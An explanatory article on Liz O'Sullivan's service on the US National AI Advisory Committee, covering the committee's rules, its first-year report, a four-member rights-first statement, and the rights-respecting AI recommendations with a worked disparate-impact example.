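# Liz O'Sullivan's service on the US National AI Advisory Committee

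## The appointment in April 2022 and what the committee was for

Liz O'Sullivan, a technology executive, was one of the 27 original members of the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) and served from April 2022 to April 2025. Congress created the committee to advise the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. It had no power over companies or agencies. During the term, O'Sullivan signed a statement with three colleagues asking the committee to put civil and human rights first, and co-chaired a working group on what the committee called rights-respecting AI.

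O'Sullivan (the committee's own biography uses "they") studied philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and then spent about a decade on the business side of AI startups in New York. In early 2017 they joined Clarifai, which makes image-recognition software, and led a team that collected and labelled training data. The University of Washington's *Responsible AI Systems & Experiences (RAISE)* (2021) lists the post as head of annotations, while UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI* lists it as director of customer solutions. Clarifai was working on Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that applied AI to drone images. In January 2019 O'Sullivan asked the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, to sign a public pledge against developing lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick out and kill a target without a human decision. O'Sullivan resigned after Zeiler told a company-wide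 meeting that he was willing to sell such technology to the government, according to O'Sullivan's essay for the ACLU, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019). The Business Journal reported Zeiler's view that the Maven work fitted Clarifai's mission.

After resigning, O'Sullivan became a campaigner but stayed in the industry. They joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and advised the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They told Julia Angwin (2021) of the news site The Markup that they had also spoken at the United Nations on the campaign's behalf. They co-founded Arthur, which sells software for monitoring AI models in use, and became the first technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York nonprofit that goes to court over civil liberties. In May 2021 they left both to take over Parity, researcher Rumman Chowdhury's AI risk company.

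The appointment notice from the U.S. Department of Commerce lists Parity beside O'Sullivan's name. Thirteen months later, the committee's first-year report, NAIAC (2023), called them chief executive of "the algorithmic risk platform Vera". Parity and Vera are very probably the same company. The report's biography goes straight from Arthur to Vera, as does a later one from Northern Kentucky University (NKU), so if Vera was a different company, both leave out one that O'Sullivan had run for well over a year. Vera could also have been a new firm under the same chief executive, but that fits the evidence less well. Computer Weekly was still quoting O'Sullivan as head of Parity after an audit that ended in early November 2022, so any change of name came in the six months or so before the report.

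### What Congress asked for

The committee's legal basis is section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The Act launched a National AI Initiative to keep the United States ahead in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare the workforce, and coordinate AI work across civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services. It required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a committee of outside experts to advise on the Initiative.

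The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, lists thirteen matters for advice. American competitiveness comes first. Others include the state of the science ("including progress toward artificial general intelligence"), jobs and training, cooperation with allies, and several points about how the government runs and funds the Initiative itself. Two of the thirteen matter most for O'Sullivan's later work:

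- The tenth duty is to advise on whether the Initiative deals adequately with "ethical, legal, safety, security, and other appropriate societal issues".
- The twelfth covers "accountability and legal rights". It includes the oversight of AI systems by "regulatory and nonregulatory approaches", the responsibility for any violation of existing law by an AI system, and ways to balance "advancing innovation while protecting individual rights".

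The twelfth duty puts innovation and rights in the same clause and does not rank them. Members who wanted rights to come first could cite it, as could members who feared that new rules would slow the industry. The officials who welcomed the appointments also emphasized different goals, though neither denied the other's point. Don Graves, the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, tied responsible AI to "our strategic competition with China", while Alondra Nelson, who then headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke of protecting civil rights and civil liberties. When the committee began work, it had not agreed on an order of priorities, and the law did not set one.

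The Act also required the committee's chair to create a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, and listed facial recognition and bias first among its topics. The committee's first report to the President and Congress was due by 1 January 2022, more than three months before the committee had any members.

### How the government chose the members

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards, ran the committee on the Secretary's behalf. The call for nominations (NIST, 2021) went out on 8 September 2021 and barred registered federal lobbyists from serving in an individual capacity. By the 25 October deadline, 487 people had been validly nominated. Nominees who passed the first selection then underwent a security and conflict-of-interest review, filed a financial disclosure statement and certified that they were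 neither lobbyists nor foreign agents.

The Secretary picked 27 members, about one nominee in eighteen, though the actual selection rate is uncertain because the same call for nominations also served the law enforcement subcommittee. NIST's copy of the announcement, *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, is dated 14 April 2022. According to UC San Diego (2022), the three-year term of David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist appointed in the same intake, began on 15 April. The committee held its first public meeting on 4 May. Nextgov's *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board* dates the committee's creation to late 2021, but the committee's own report dates it to April 2022.

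Going by the employers listed in the notice, twelve of the 27 members worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, IBM and Anthropic. A thirteenth, Victoria Espinel, ran the software industry's trade association. Seven came from universities, and seven from nonprofits, policy groups and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. An employer's name reveals little about a member like O'Sullivan, who is counted in the company group but was one of the few on the list who had publicly quit a technology company over what it was willing to sell.

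### The rules for members

Members were unpaid, though their travel expenses could be covered. They were "special government employees", a legal category for outside experts who advise the government part-time and are subject to federal ethics law while doing so.

The main ethics rule barred members from deliberating or voting on matters in which they had a financial interest, unless an exception applied or officials granted a waiver. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an employer counted as the member's own. The rule covered general policy as well as cases about a named company, so it could apply to O'Sullivan. Parity's business was auditing AI tools and managing their risks, and the committee's remit included how the country should oversee such tools. Executives from the large AI developers had the same potential conflict on a far bigger scale.

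Members who mentioned their seat while speaking for themselves also had to say that the views were their own. In the first-year report, the disclaimer had to cover the committee, NIST and the Commerce Department. The list in NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) also included the White House science office, several other departments, the President and the US government as a whole. O'Sullivan's interviews and conference talks from these years are therefore good evidence of personal views but no evidence of what the committee had decided.

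### From a draft to a recommendation

Most of the writing began in working groups, where a few members took briefings, studied existing laws and programmes, and drafted text. O'Sullivan sat on two of the five groups in the first year. A group had to send its draft to the full committee rather than to the White House. The committee debated the draft at a public meeting and could adopt it as a recommendation.

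Under the 2024 charter, which dates from late in O'Sullivan's term, subcommittees must report to the full committee and may not directly advise NIST, the Secretary, the Initiative Office or the President. Their recommendations can go out only after the full committee has deliberated and agreed on them. A NIST official, the designated federal officer, approves the agenda and attends every meeting. The quorum is a simple majority of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter, or exactly half if the membership is an even number. With 26 members and no conflicts, the quorum was 13.

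The committee also published papers that were not recommendations. NIST's *NAIAC Document Archive* (2025) lists these separately as "non-decisional documents", including findings, panel proceedings and a report of insights from the second year. Such a paper can explain an issue or record invited speakers' views without asking the government to act.

All this limits how much of the advice anyone can credit to one member. The strongest evidence is a text that O'Sullivan signed, such as the 2023 statement with Janet Haven, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, which gives the views of those four people only. Work that O'Sullivan led is almost as strong. A co-chair has a large say in what a group takes up and how it frames the problem, but also needs the other members' support.

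Ordinary membership of a working group means only that O'Sullivan had the chance to shape a draft. It doesn't establish which sentences, if any, they wrote. One of O'Sullivan's first-year groups had eleven members, not counting the committee's chair and vice chair, who belonged to every group.

Documents issued by the whole committee show the least about any individual member. The first-year report says it represents the consensus of the full committee, and its acknowledgements add that it may not reflect "the complete opinion of each individual Committee member". A member might have argued for a recommendation, accepted it for the sake of agreement, stepped aside because of a conflict, or missed the meeting. An individual objection would appear in the minutes and video recordings that the committee posted of its public meetings. When the committee adopted a draft from a group that O'Sullivan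 had co-chaired, O'Sullivan had helped to lead the drafting, but the committee made the recommendation.

### Two documents the committee argued over

The two texts at the centre of the later disagreements both came out after O'Sullivan joined. The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

The framework is voluntary guidance that Congress had told NIST to write. It is meant to help organisations that build or use AI find and deal with a system's risks at every stage of its life. It sorts this work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a company that wants software to rank job applicants would govern by setting its policies and deciding who is responsible for the software. Governing continues throughout the other three functions. The company would map by working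 out what the tool is for, whom it affects and how it could harm them. It would then measure by testing for those harms, such as by checking whether the tool scores equally qualified men and women differently. Finally, it would manage by fixing the tool, restricting it, watching it more closely or dropping it, depending on the results. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, a point that O'Sullivan's working group took up in 2023.

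Before joining the committee, O'Sullivan (2021) responded on behalf of Parity to NIST's request for public comments on its plans for the framework. *Response to AI Risk Management Framework RFI (NIST-2021-0004)* drew on the company's work with AI teams in financial services and healthcare. NIST both wrote the framework and staffed the committee that advised on its use.

The Blueprint came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy and has no legal force either. It sets out five protections for people whose lives are affected by automated systems. Systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should have control over data about them, should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached its result, and should be able to turn to a human instead where appropriate.

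When software ranks a job applicant last, a company using the framework asks whether it tested the tool properly and whether it can accept the remaining risk, while an applicant using the Blueprint asks whether anyone told them about the software, whether it treated them fairly and whether a person will review their case. A company could work carefully through the framework's four functions, conclude that a certain rate of unfair rejections was tolerable, and still leave that applicant without the Blueprint's protections.

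## The first-year report and the joint statement by four members, 2022 to 2023

### Two working groups and the October hearings

The committee divided its first year's work among five working groups, and each member joined two. O'Sullivan joined Leadership in Trustworthy AI, chaired by Victoria Espinel, and Leadership in Research and Development, co-chaired by Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft Research. The trustworthy AI group's work was based on the tenth and twelfth duties in the Act, which covered societal issues and legal rights. It was to work out how the country could lead in trustworthy systems and how to assess and govern them. The research group looked at long-term federal investment in AI research.

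Apart from the committee's chair and vice chair, four people sat on both groups: O'Sullivan, Howard, the Cornell computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, and Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society. Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, who later signed the joint statement with Haven and O'Sullivan, also sat together on two groups, one on the workforce and one on international cooperation. None of the four signatories belonged to the fifth group, on US leadership and competitiveness.

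On 12 October 2022 the committee heard five panels of outside experts at Stanford University. On the trustworthy AI panel, Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia, Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, discussed what the government could do better to make AI systems fair. Catherine Aiken of Georgetown University, Percy Liang of Stanford and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, spoke about research, including whether more public money could narrow the gap between universities and industry.

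The first-year report used some of this testimony. Its chapter on research cited the trustworthy AI panel three times, once to support the point that the government has no system for identifying the research it funds on the social aspects of AI (NAIAC, 2023). The report also cited a paper by Gilman on public participation in two chapters. Evidence given to one of O'Sullivan's groups was therefore used on the other group's subject, and any of the members who sat on both could have passed it on.

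### What the committee recommended

The report is dated May 2023 and came out on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). It contains 14 objectives and 24 actions, ten of them under the heading of trustworthy AI. Seven of those ten concern federal leadership, staffing and budgets. The competitiveness group focused on how the government organises its AI work, so these seven are weak evidence of what O'Sullivan's groups did, despite their heading.

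One of the seven was a permanent Chief Responsible AI Officer. The officer would be based in the White House budget office or the National AI Initiative Office and get agencies to apply common principles for trustworthy AI, using the AI Risk Management Framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

The other three trustworthy AI actions, and all three on research, fall squarely within O'Sullivan's two groups.

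The committee's first recommended action was to spread use of the AI Risk Management Framework. It wanted the President to issue an executive order directing at least three agencies to try the framework and report within a year on what had and had not worked. The budget office, the Initiative Office or another body would then review the results and decide whether to extend the pilot. For companies, the committee preferred training and encouragement, but it also suggested stronger measures. The government could attach conditions to federal funding, and the budget office could issue guidance for agencies to check that contractors had adopted the framework or something similar. Although the framework was voluntary, companies that wanted federal contracts might then have found it hard to refuse.

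The committee held that existing discrimination law already covers AI. An employer that rejects disabled applicants, for example, can break the Americans with Disabilities Act whether or not it uses software to do so. Enforcement was the weak point, because the Justice Department's programme on civil rights and AI listed one attorney, and the department wanted 24 full-time staff, including 15 attorneys. The committee backed at least $4.45 million to pay for the expansion. Congress funded 16 attorney positions there for fiscal year 2023, according to Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023). That equals the existing attorney plus the 15 the department had asked for, so the committee was probably endorsing a request for attorneys that Congress had already granted.

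The committee's point about evidence in discrimination cases was more useful. To bring such a case, prosecutors often have to show a court that someone was plausibly disadvantaged because of race, sex or another protected status, or because of a specific policy. With AI, the proof may be in training data and model settings that only the company can see. A civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over documents or information, could help investigators obtain it. The Justice Department could already issue such demands in antitrust and fraud cases. The committee did not recommend the same power for algorithmic discrimination, but asked the government to determine whether it would be helpful.

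The committee proposed a task force drawn from four federal bodies to help small and medium-sized organisations, which rarely have staff to spare for AI governance. The task force would set up a centre with public and private funding to test practical methods, train people and publish everything under open licences. Most of the centre's projects would have to address needs it had identified with affected communities and the wider public. Industry could help pay, but commercial considerations were not to guide the work.

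The research chapter opens with what the committee called sociotechnical research, the study of AI together with the people and institutions around it. A purely technical test of a hospital's triage software might measure how often it ranks patients correctly. In a sociotechnical study, researchers would also observe how nurses use the rankings, ask patients about their experience with the system, and consider whether the hospital needed software for triage. The committee wanted the National Science Foundation to fund such methods and NIST to build them into its testing.

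The other two research actions concerned an AI Research and Innovation Observatory and a national AI research resource. The observatory would track AI progress worldwide, federal spending on AI and the government's own use of it, and report at least every three years. The resource would give computing power and data to students, nonprofits, startups and others who could not afford them. A federal task force had finished a plan for the resource in January 2023, and the committee urged the White House to carry it out. The committee also warned against "the further centralization of power within industry", a concern in keeping with the joint statement.

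### Where the four members disagreed

Haven's institute published the joint statement on 24 April 2023, taking it from the public draft of the report. In *Member Perspective*, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) began by saying they were pleased to see many of the recommendations advance and thought them valuable for immediate needs. They described the past year's work by agencies and through executive orders as positive and important. They did not mention the AI Risk Management Framework.

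The four had argued inside the committee for basing all its work on a framework of rights, such as the Blueprint. They reasoned that AI changes quickly, so policy needs values that will outlast any particular technology. The committee had only mentioned the Blueprint, and they objected that this was "insufficient".

They had a point, although the committee had taken more from the Blueprint than it acknowledged. In the introduction, NAIAC listed "core beliefs" that follow the Blueprint's five protections almost one for one. After that, the report used the Blueprint as a supporting reference. It took its definitions of "AI system" and "trustworthy AI" from the AI Risk Management Framework, which was also the subject of its opening recommendation and of another to promote the framework abroad. The report recommended that agencies run a pilot under the framework, but it recommended nothing comparable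 for the Blueprint.

The four then asked the committee to commit to a national strategy that "prioritizes civil and human rights over corporate concerns". Their reasons were that AI companies had amassed an immense share of money, data, computing power and talent, and that there was overwhelming evidence of AI's effects on society. The version in the final report is more explicit about harm, changing "societal impact" in the April text to "societal impacts and harms".

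The four members' statement conflicted with the rest of the report. In its federal leadership proposals, the committee recommended an Emerging Technology Council, possibly under the Vice President, that would treat three concerns equally, namely civil rights and equity, the economy, and national security. Equal treatment lets officials give up some protection of rights for economic gain when the two conflict, and the four members wanted rights to come first.

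### The case for starting from risk

The committee's chair and vice chair, Miriam Vogel and James Manyika, set out the opposing approach in their opening letter. They wrote that governance must start with a system's risks and benefits for a particular use and audience, before anyone decides whether and how to go ahead. Espinel, who had chaired O'Sullivan's trustworthy AI group, made the practical case in her own perspective. She wrote that the AI Risk Management Framework gave companies specific steps for each stage of design, development and use, and that a government pilot would turn principles into practice. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another member of the group, wrote that her company had advocated risk-based regulation. She also thought developers must ask whether they should build some systems at all, which is close to what a rights advocate would want them to ask.

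The European Union was preparing an AI law that also sorted systems by risk, and the committee hoped the framework could become a "common language" that would help American companies comply with rules abroad.

These are good arguments for using the framework. A hiring manager who has promised to respect applicants' rights still has to decide what to test, how often, and who will fix the problems, and the framework helps with that. The arguments are weaker support for making risk the foundation, because the people who bear the risk may have no say in how much of it the organisation accepts.

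The Blueprint also had a serious weakness, since nobody could enforce it. In its first year, it seems to have had little influence on how the federal government handled AI. Public concern after high-profile AI releases and agencies' obligation to follow direct executive orders probably mattered more, though confirming this would take more rigorous research. The four could not have known this in April 2023, when the Blueprint was six months old. The Blueprint's limited influence weakens their case for basing the committee's work on it but strengthens their case for legislation. It also counts against relying on voluntary risk guidance. The committee evidently recognized this problem, since it wanted an executive order to get even three agencies to try the framework.

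The need for consensus made a rights-first report unlikely in any case. Nearly half of the committee's 26 remaining members worked for companies (one of the original 27 had left in October 2022 for a job at the Commerce Department). Vogel told an audience at Brookings (2023) that members served in their individual capacity, so it would be unfair to treat the executives as company delegates. Even so, a text that had to satisfy all the members was far more likely to mention the Blueprint than to put rights above corporate concerns.

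The four members left their names on the report and published their joint statement in its section for members' perspectives. Ten members contributed seven texts to that section, and theirs was the only joint one and the only one to criticize the report. It amounted to a dissent, though it was not called one. The other 16 members contributed nothing to the section, which is not evidence of what they thought of the statement.

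### What the four asked for

Their most ambitious request was for Congress to pass legislation protecting citizens and non-citizens from harms that researchers had already identified, starting with basic, comprehensive data privacy. The committee had called data privacy "paramount" but did not include such a law among its 24 actions. This may be partly because it was advising the President, who can order a pilot but cannot pass a statute. But that does not fully explain the omission, because the same report asked Congress for at least $60 million to set up an international research institute.

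Beyond legislation, Haven and colleagues called for "participatory, public interest audits and impact assessments". An impact assessment normally estimates a system's effects before anyone relies on it, while an audit checks how a system behaves. In participatory versions, the people affected take part, perhaps by helping to choose which harms to look for. The four also wanted ways to reduce any harm found and to provide redress. A job applicant rejected by faulty software, for example, might get compensation or a new review by a person.

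The committee had partly addressed this by recommending that federal agencies assess how their own AI systems affected different groups and have processes for reporting and redressing harm. The four members wanted accountability built into all AI development and use, not only that of federal agencies. O'Sullivan's company stood to gain from more audits, but the other signatories worked for a research institute, a trade union federation and a law school and had no obvious commercial interest in them.

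The four also objected that the report had left out AI in the criminal legal system, and they demanded that the Law Enforcement Subcommittee convene immediately. Vogel and Manyika acknowledged the omission in their letter and explained that Congress had assigned the subject to the subcommittee. Vogel had created the subcommittee in May 2022, but it had no members until April 2023, the month the joint statement came out. The Leadership Conference (2023), a coalition of civil rights organisations, had written to the committee in February, urging it to get the subcommittee started and citing the Blueprint.

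The April appointments addressed part of the complaint by allowing the subcommittee to start work. But it had lost most of a year, and the first-year report still went to the President with nothing on police use of facial recognition. The subcommittee published its own first report in February 2024.

The four also wanted new protections for people in low-wage and insecure jobs, where employers increasingly use software to hire, monitor, manage and fire. The committee's report proposed no new limits on how employers could use software to watch or dismiss staff. Its six workforce actions were mostly about finding and training people with AI skills. In one on better labour-market data, the committee asked the Labor Department to consider gig workers' health and their vulnerability to technology. The report also discussed discrimination in hiring in its chapter on trustworthy AI. Ballantyne and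 Pasquale had both served on the workforce group, so they were asking for more than their own group had managed to get into the report.

The four also wanted the committee to study AI systems that imitate people and those that operate out of sight in care work, education, health care, public benefits and housing. Someone whose benefits stop because of a hidden score may not know that there is an automated decision to challenge.

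Their last demand was for more public deliberation. Members held a range of views on how to govern AI, and the four thought the public should see those differences, judge them and join the discussion. In its first year the committee had held three public meetings and, by March 2023, received 51 comments. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that promotes technology based on fundamental rights and the rule of law, had been pressing the committee for months. It accused the committee of breaking federal advisory committee law by not publishing its proposed recommendations around its February 2023 meeting. In CAIDP (2023), a statement dated 3 March, the group sent its own views on the report to the President. An outside group was therefore calling for openness before the four published their statement, although there is no evidence that they coordinated with it.

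The four believed that a more public process would help members who wanted to focus on rights. This was optimistic, because well-organised industries are usually good at taking part in consultations, and the Copyright Alliance and the News/Media Alliance had also sent comments. Openness was still worthwhile, since outsiders could not judge a compromise without knowing what members had disagreed about.

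The committee became more open in its second year. It held public sessions nearly every month, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024). In June 2023 it also took briefings from leaders in disability rights, trade unions and groups such as Black in AI and Indigenous in AI, whose comments appear in NAIAC's *Exploring the Impact of AI* (2023). These speakers were invited, so the briefings added new perspectives but didn't give the general public a chance to deliberate. The committee also reorganised its working groups, and the four signatories became the only members of a new group on rights-respecting AI, which Haven and O'Sullivan co-chaired.

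## The working group on rights-respecting AI, 2023

The new group was one of nine that replaced the original five in June 2023, according to NIST. The four signatories were its only members, so they could finish a draft without first persuading colleagues from industry.

NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023) takes on a narrower question than the April statement. It starts from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the committee had already endorsed, and considers what civil rights require of an agency that uses it. It mentions neither the Blueprint nor human rights. Starting from the framework was shrewd, because members who had backed it could hardly object to a discussion of how to apply it.

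O'Sullivan may have sat on a second group that year, as every member had in the first year, but the known member lists do not show one. Two of the other eight groups named their members in their papers. NAIAC's *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023) lists six members for the group on generative AI, and NAIAC's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023) lists nine for the group on regulation, including Haven, Ballantyne and Pasquale. O'Sullivan was on neither, so any second group would have been one of the other six.

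### The argument of the September paper

The full committee discussed the group's paper on 12 September 2023. The paper's heading includes the word "Proposal", but a disclaimer states that it explains concepts, makes no formal recommendations and does not represent the full committee's views. NAIAC nevertheless listed the paper among its own findings in its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). Given the disclaimer, the paper is better read as the working group's opinion than as the committee's.

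The argument starts from the first-year report's proposal for a federal pilot of NIST's framework. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves each user to set its own, because the right level depends on the organisation and on what the system is for. To show how much the use matters, the regulation group gave the example of a language model that an employer could use to decide whom to hire, or an applicant could use to find suitable vacancies.

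Under the framework, an organisation should safely stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, and should not resume until it can manage those risks. The four concluded that an agency adopting the framework, like a company, has to set a risk tolerance. Otherwise it cannot tell when to stop.

Finally, they argued that the government is not free to set whatever tolerance for AI risk it likes. They traced civil rights from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 through the Fourteenth Amendment to the anti-discrimination and voting laws of the 1960s and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. They wrote that civil rights are "a core, constitutive feature of national citizenship" and that the government's commitment to them could not waver when it decided which AI risks to accept.

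The earlier steps are sound and follow closely from NIST's own text. NIST told organisations to define a reasonable tolerance "where established guidelines do not exist", and civil rights law is clearly an established guideline. The last step is incomplete because a duty to protect civil rights does not specify how large a chance of violating them an agency may accept. Every method of screening people, including review by human clerks, has some chance of discriminating, so an agency needs a standard for how much is acceptable, and the four did not offer one.

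Their emphasis on citizenship was also odd. In April they had asked for protection for non-citizens too, and in a footnote they quoted the passage of the Fourteenth Amendment that guarantees equal protection to "any person".

### What the committee adopted in October

The full committee turned the argument into three recommendations in NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023). They are dated October 2023, so the committee probably adopted them on 19 October, at its only public meeting that month.

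The first recommendation is that AI "cannot be used in ways that violate civil rights" and that agencies working in areas that involve those rights, such as housing, criminal justice, employment and voting, should set their risk tolerance accordingly. Agencies may use the best available technology, including algorithms and data sets, to minimise the risk of a violation. If even the best technology is too risky, they may decide not to use AI. The committee added that the government would use its enforcement powers to make private companies comply with civil rights law.

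Under the second recommendation, each agency should define algorithmic discrimination and other harms from automated systems within its own jurisdiction, with examples and specific guidance. The definitions should build on the one in President Biden's Executive Order 14091 of February 2023. The committee pointed to an April 2023 joint statement by four enforcement agencies and May 2023 guidance on AI in hiring from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) as models. Agencies should also advise private companies on how to reduce the risks.

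The third recommendation is that regulators responsible for laws such as the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Voting Rights Act should have enough technical skill to investigate algorithmic discrimination on their own initiative. The committee suggested that they receive more money and staff and consider creating specialised offices, inside existing civil rights offices where possible. These would employ lawyers, computer scientists, ethicists and researchers who study technology in its social setting. The Federal Trade Commission's new Office of Technology was a possible model.

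The committee's version is more practical than the September paper and broader in scope, since the four had written only about the government's own use of the framework. It is also softer on unacceptable risks, where the argument should be strongest. The four had quoted NIST's advice that organisations should stop using systems with such risks. The committee omitted this and wrote that agencies "may elect to not use AI at all". An agency could read the recommendation's heading as a prohibition and the text beneath it as a list of options.

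The working group's influence is clear in the final text. The committee kept the title, the reasoning about risk tolerance and the word "constitutive", as well as the phrase "This Proposed Recommendation", which was apparently left over from a draft. The passage on the best available technology cites a 2019 law review article by Pasquale, so that idea probably came from him.

The adopted text overstated the scope of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The committee wrote that Title VI forbids agencies to develop or fund discriminatory AI systems, but the law applies to programmes that receive federal money, such as a state benefits office or a university. When a federal agency runs a system itself, the limits come mainly from the Constitution and other statutes.

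### An invented example of risk tolerance

In a hypothetical example, a federal agency uses software to screen job applicants. A thousand people apply from each of two racial groups, and the software approves 60% of one group and 42% of the other for interview. The ratio is 42 divided by 60, or 0.70.

The agency could set its tolerance by weighing costs and benefits. If the tool approved both groups at 60%, another 180 people would get interviews. If the tool saves $300,000 a year in staff time and officials put the cost of each lost interview at $1,000, the total cost is $180,000 and they keep the tool. At $2,000 per interview, the cost is $360,000 and they drop it. The decision depends on the dollar value officials assign to a lost interview, and rejected applicants have no say in that value. However, the method has a long history in American government. The NAIAC regulation group, which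 included three of the four signatories, noted that successive administrations had made balancing costs and benefits central to regulation.

An agency that follows civil rights law applies a different test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment, including federal jobs. It prohibits intentional discrimination and also some practices with a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantage a protected group even if nobody intended it. To spot such practices, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, enforcement agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Here the threshold is 48%, so the tool fails.

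Failing the rule does not prove that the agency broke the law. The agency can defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, applicants can win by showing that the agency refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparity. If the supplier offered another version that picked equally good employees and approved 58% and 52%, a ratio of about 0.90, the agency would struggle to justify keeping the original, however much staff time it saved. The original would also be hard to justify under the recommendation to use the best available technology.

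The four-fifths rule is a crude legal test for several reasons:

- **It ignores sample size.** With only 50 applicants in each group, 30 and 21 approvals give the same ratio of 0.70, but the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, which could plausibly be chance. With 1,000 in each group it is about 8. Courts therefore often look at statistical significance, and the guidelines themselves allow for it.
- **A tool can pass and still treat groups very differently.** Approval rates of 98% and 80% give a ratio of 0.82, yet the second group's rejection rate is ten times the first's.
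- **It was written for employment.** If the agency used the same tool to award housing grants, officials could borrow the calculation but Title VII would not apply.

The rule's great advantage is that nobody has to define AI to use it, as the regulation group pointed out. But an agency needs to know each applicant's demographic group to tell whether it is within its tolerance, and the regulation group also warned that demographic data are difficult to collect.

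### What happened when the law moved

A tolerance tied to civil rights law changes when the law or its enforcement changes. That happened soon after the committee gave its advice.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14091, and with it the definition of algorithmic discrimination that the committee had told agencies to build on. The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website the same month. In April, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The order's rationale was that such liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits, when the law should treat people as individuals.

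Agencies then acted on the order. In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI rules, which cover the programmes it funds. In January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act.

These changes would not make the hypothetical hiring tool lawful. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. Rejected applicants could still sue, though probably with much less help from the government. People who depend on agency rules are worse off. Suppose a state office uses Justice Department money to compensate crime victims, and awards it using a tool with the same 0.70 ratio. Before December 2025, that ratio could have supported a federal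 investigation under Title VI. Now investigators would need evidence of intentional discrimination.

The four might reply that they had appealed to the Constitution and to civil rights history, which do not change with each administration, but that appeal would not help much with unequal results. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court has required proof of a discriminatory purpose to find that a neutral policy violates equal protection. An agency that looked only to the Constitution could accept the 0.70 ratio more easily than one that followed Title VII.

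Basing the tolerance on the Blueprint would have been no safer, since a new administration could ignore it. The events of 2025 support the call for legislation that Haven and colleagues made in April 2023, because the protection that survived best was the one Congress had written into a statute.

### Harms that break no civil rights law

Civil rights law also does not cover many AI harms. Besides bias, the regulation group listed eight kinds of concern: poor performance, lost privacy, harm to workers, environmental damage, cybersecurity, geopolitical competition, damage to democracy and existential risk. Some of these can involve civil rights, as when police surveillance falls mostly on one group, but many do not.

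Poor performance is the clearest example. If software wrongly rejects 30% of eligible benefit claimants in every racial group, the ratio between groups is 1.0 and the software passes the four-fifths rule, even though the claimants have lost money they were owed. They might have a constitutional due process claim if the agency gave them no notice or chance to appeal. In September the four left room for that argument when they wrote that civil rights mean more than freedom from discrimination and cited due process. The committee dropped that discussion in October. It referred to "other automated system harms" but gave agencies no standard for deciding how much of them to tolerate.

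The approach therefore works best as a minimum. An agency could refuse to trade away civil rights and then use the rest of the framework to limit errors, leaks and security failures. The recommendations don't prevent this, but an agency that treated them as a complete account of unacceptable risk would miss most of the regulation group's list.

### Existential and future risks

In October 2023, NAIAC also addressed the most extreme concern on that list in a two-sentence statement, *On AI and Existential Risk*. The committee said that arguments about existential risk should not distract from the need to deal with AI's existing risks or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society". It took no position on whether AI could threaten humanity's survival.

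The committee issued the statement in its own name and did not identify a drafter or working group. The first sentence suits members who wanted attention on present harms and the second those who worried about losing AI's benefits, so members may have agreed on it easily. The statement also fits O'Sullivan's priorities in 2023, but that is not evidence that O'Sullivan wrote it.

Some outsiders wanted a different emphasis. On 18 October, the day before the committee met, Thomas Larsen (2023) of the Center for AI Policy, which works to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, urged members to understand the dangers deeply and act within months.

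NAIAC discussed those dangers at greater length in *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), a set of four findings from the same month. The findings came out of a hearing that the AI Futures working group held on 3 August with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and IBM's Francesca Rossi. In his *NAIAC written statement* for the hearing, Bengio (2023) estimated that direct threats to democracy and national security from misuse were one to three years away. The committee gave no timetable and noted that experts disagreed about which risks were existential, how likely they were and when they might arrive.

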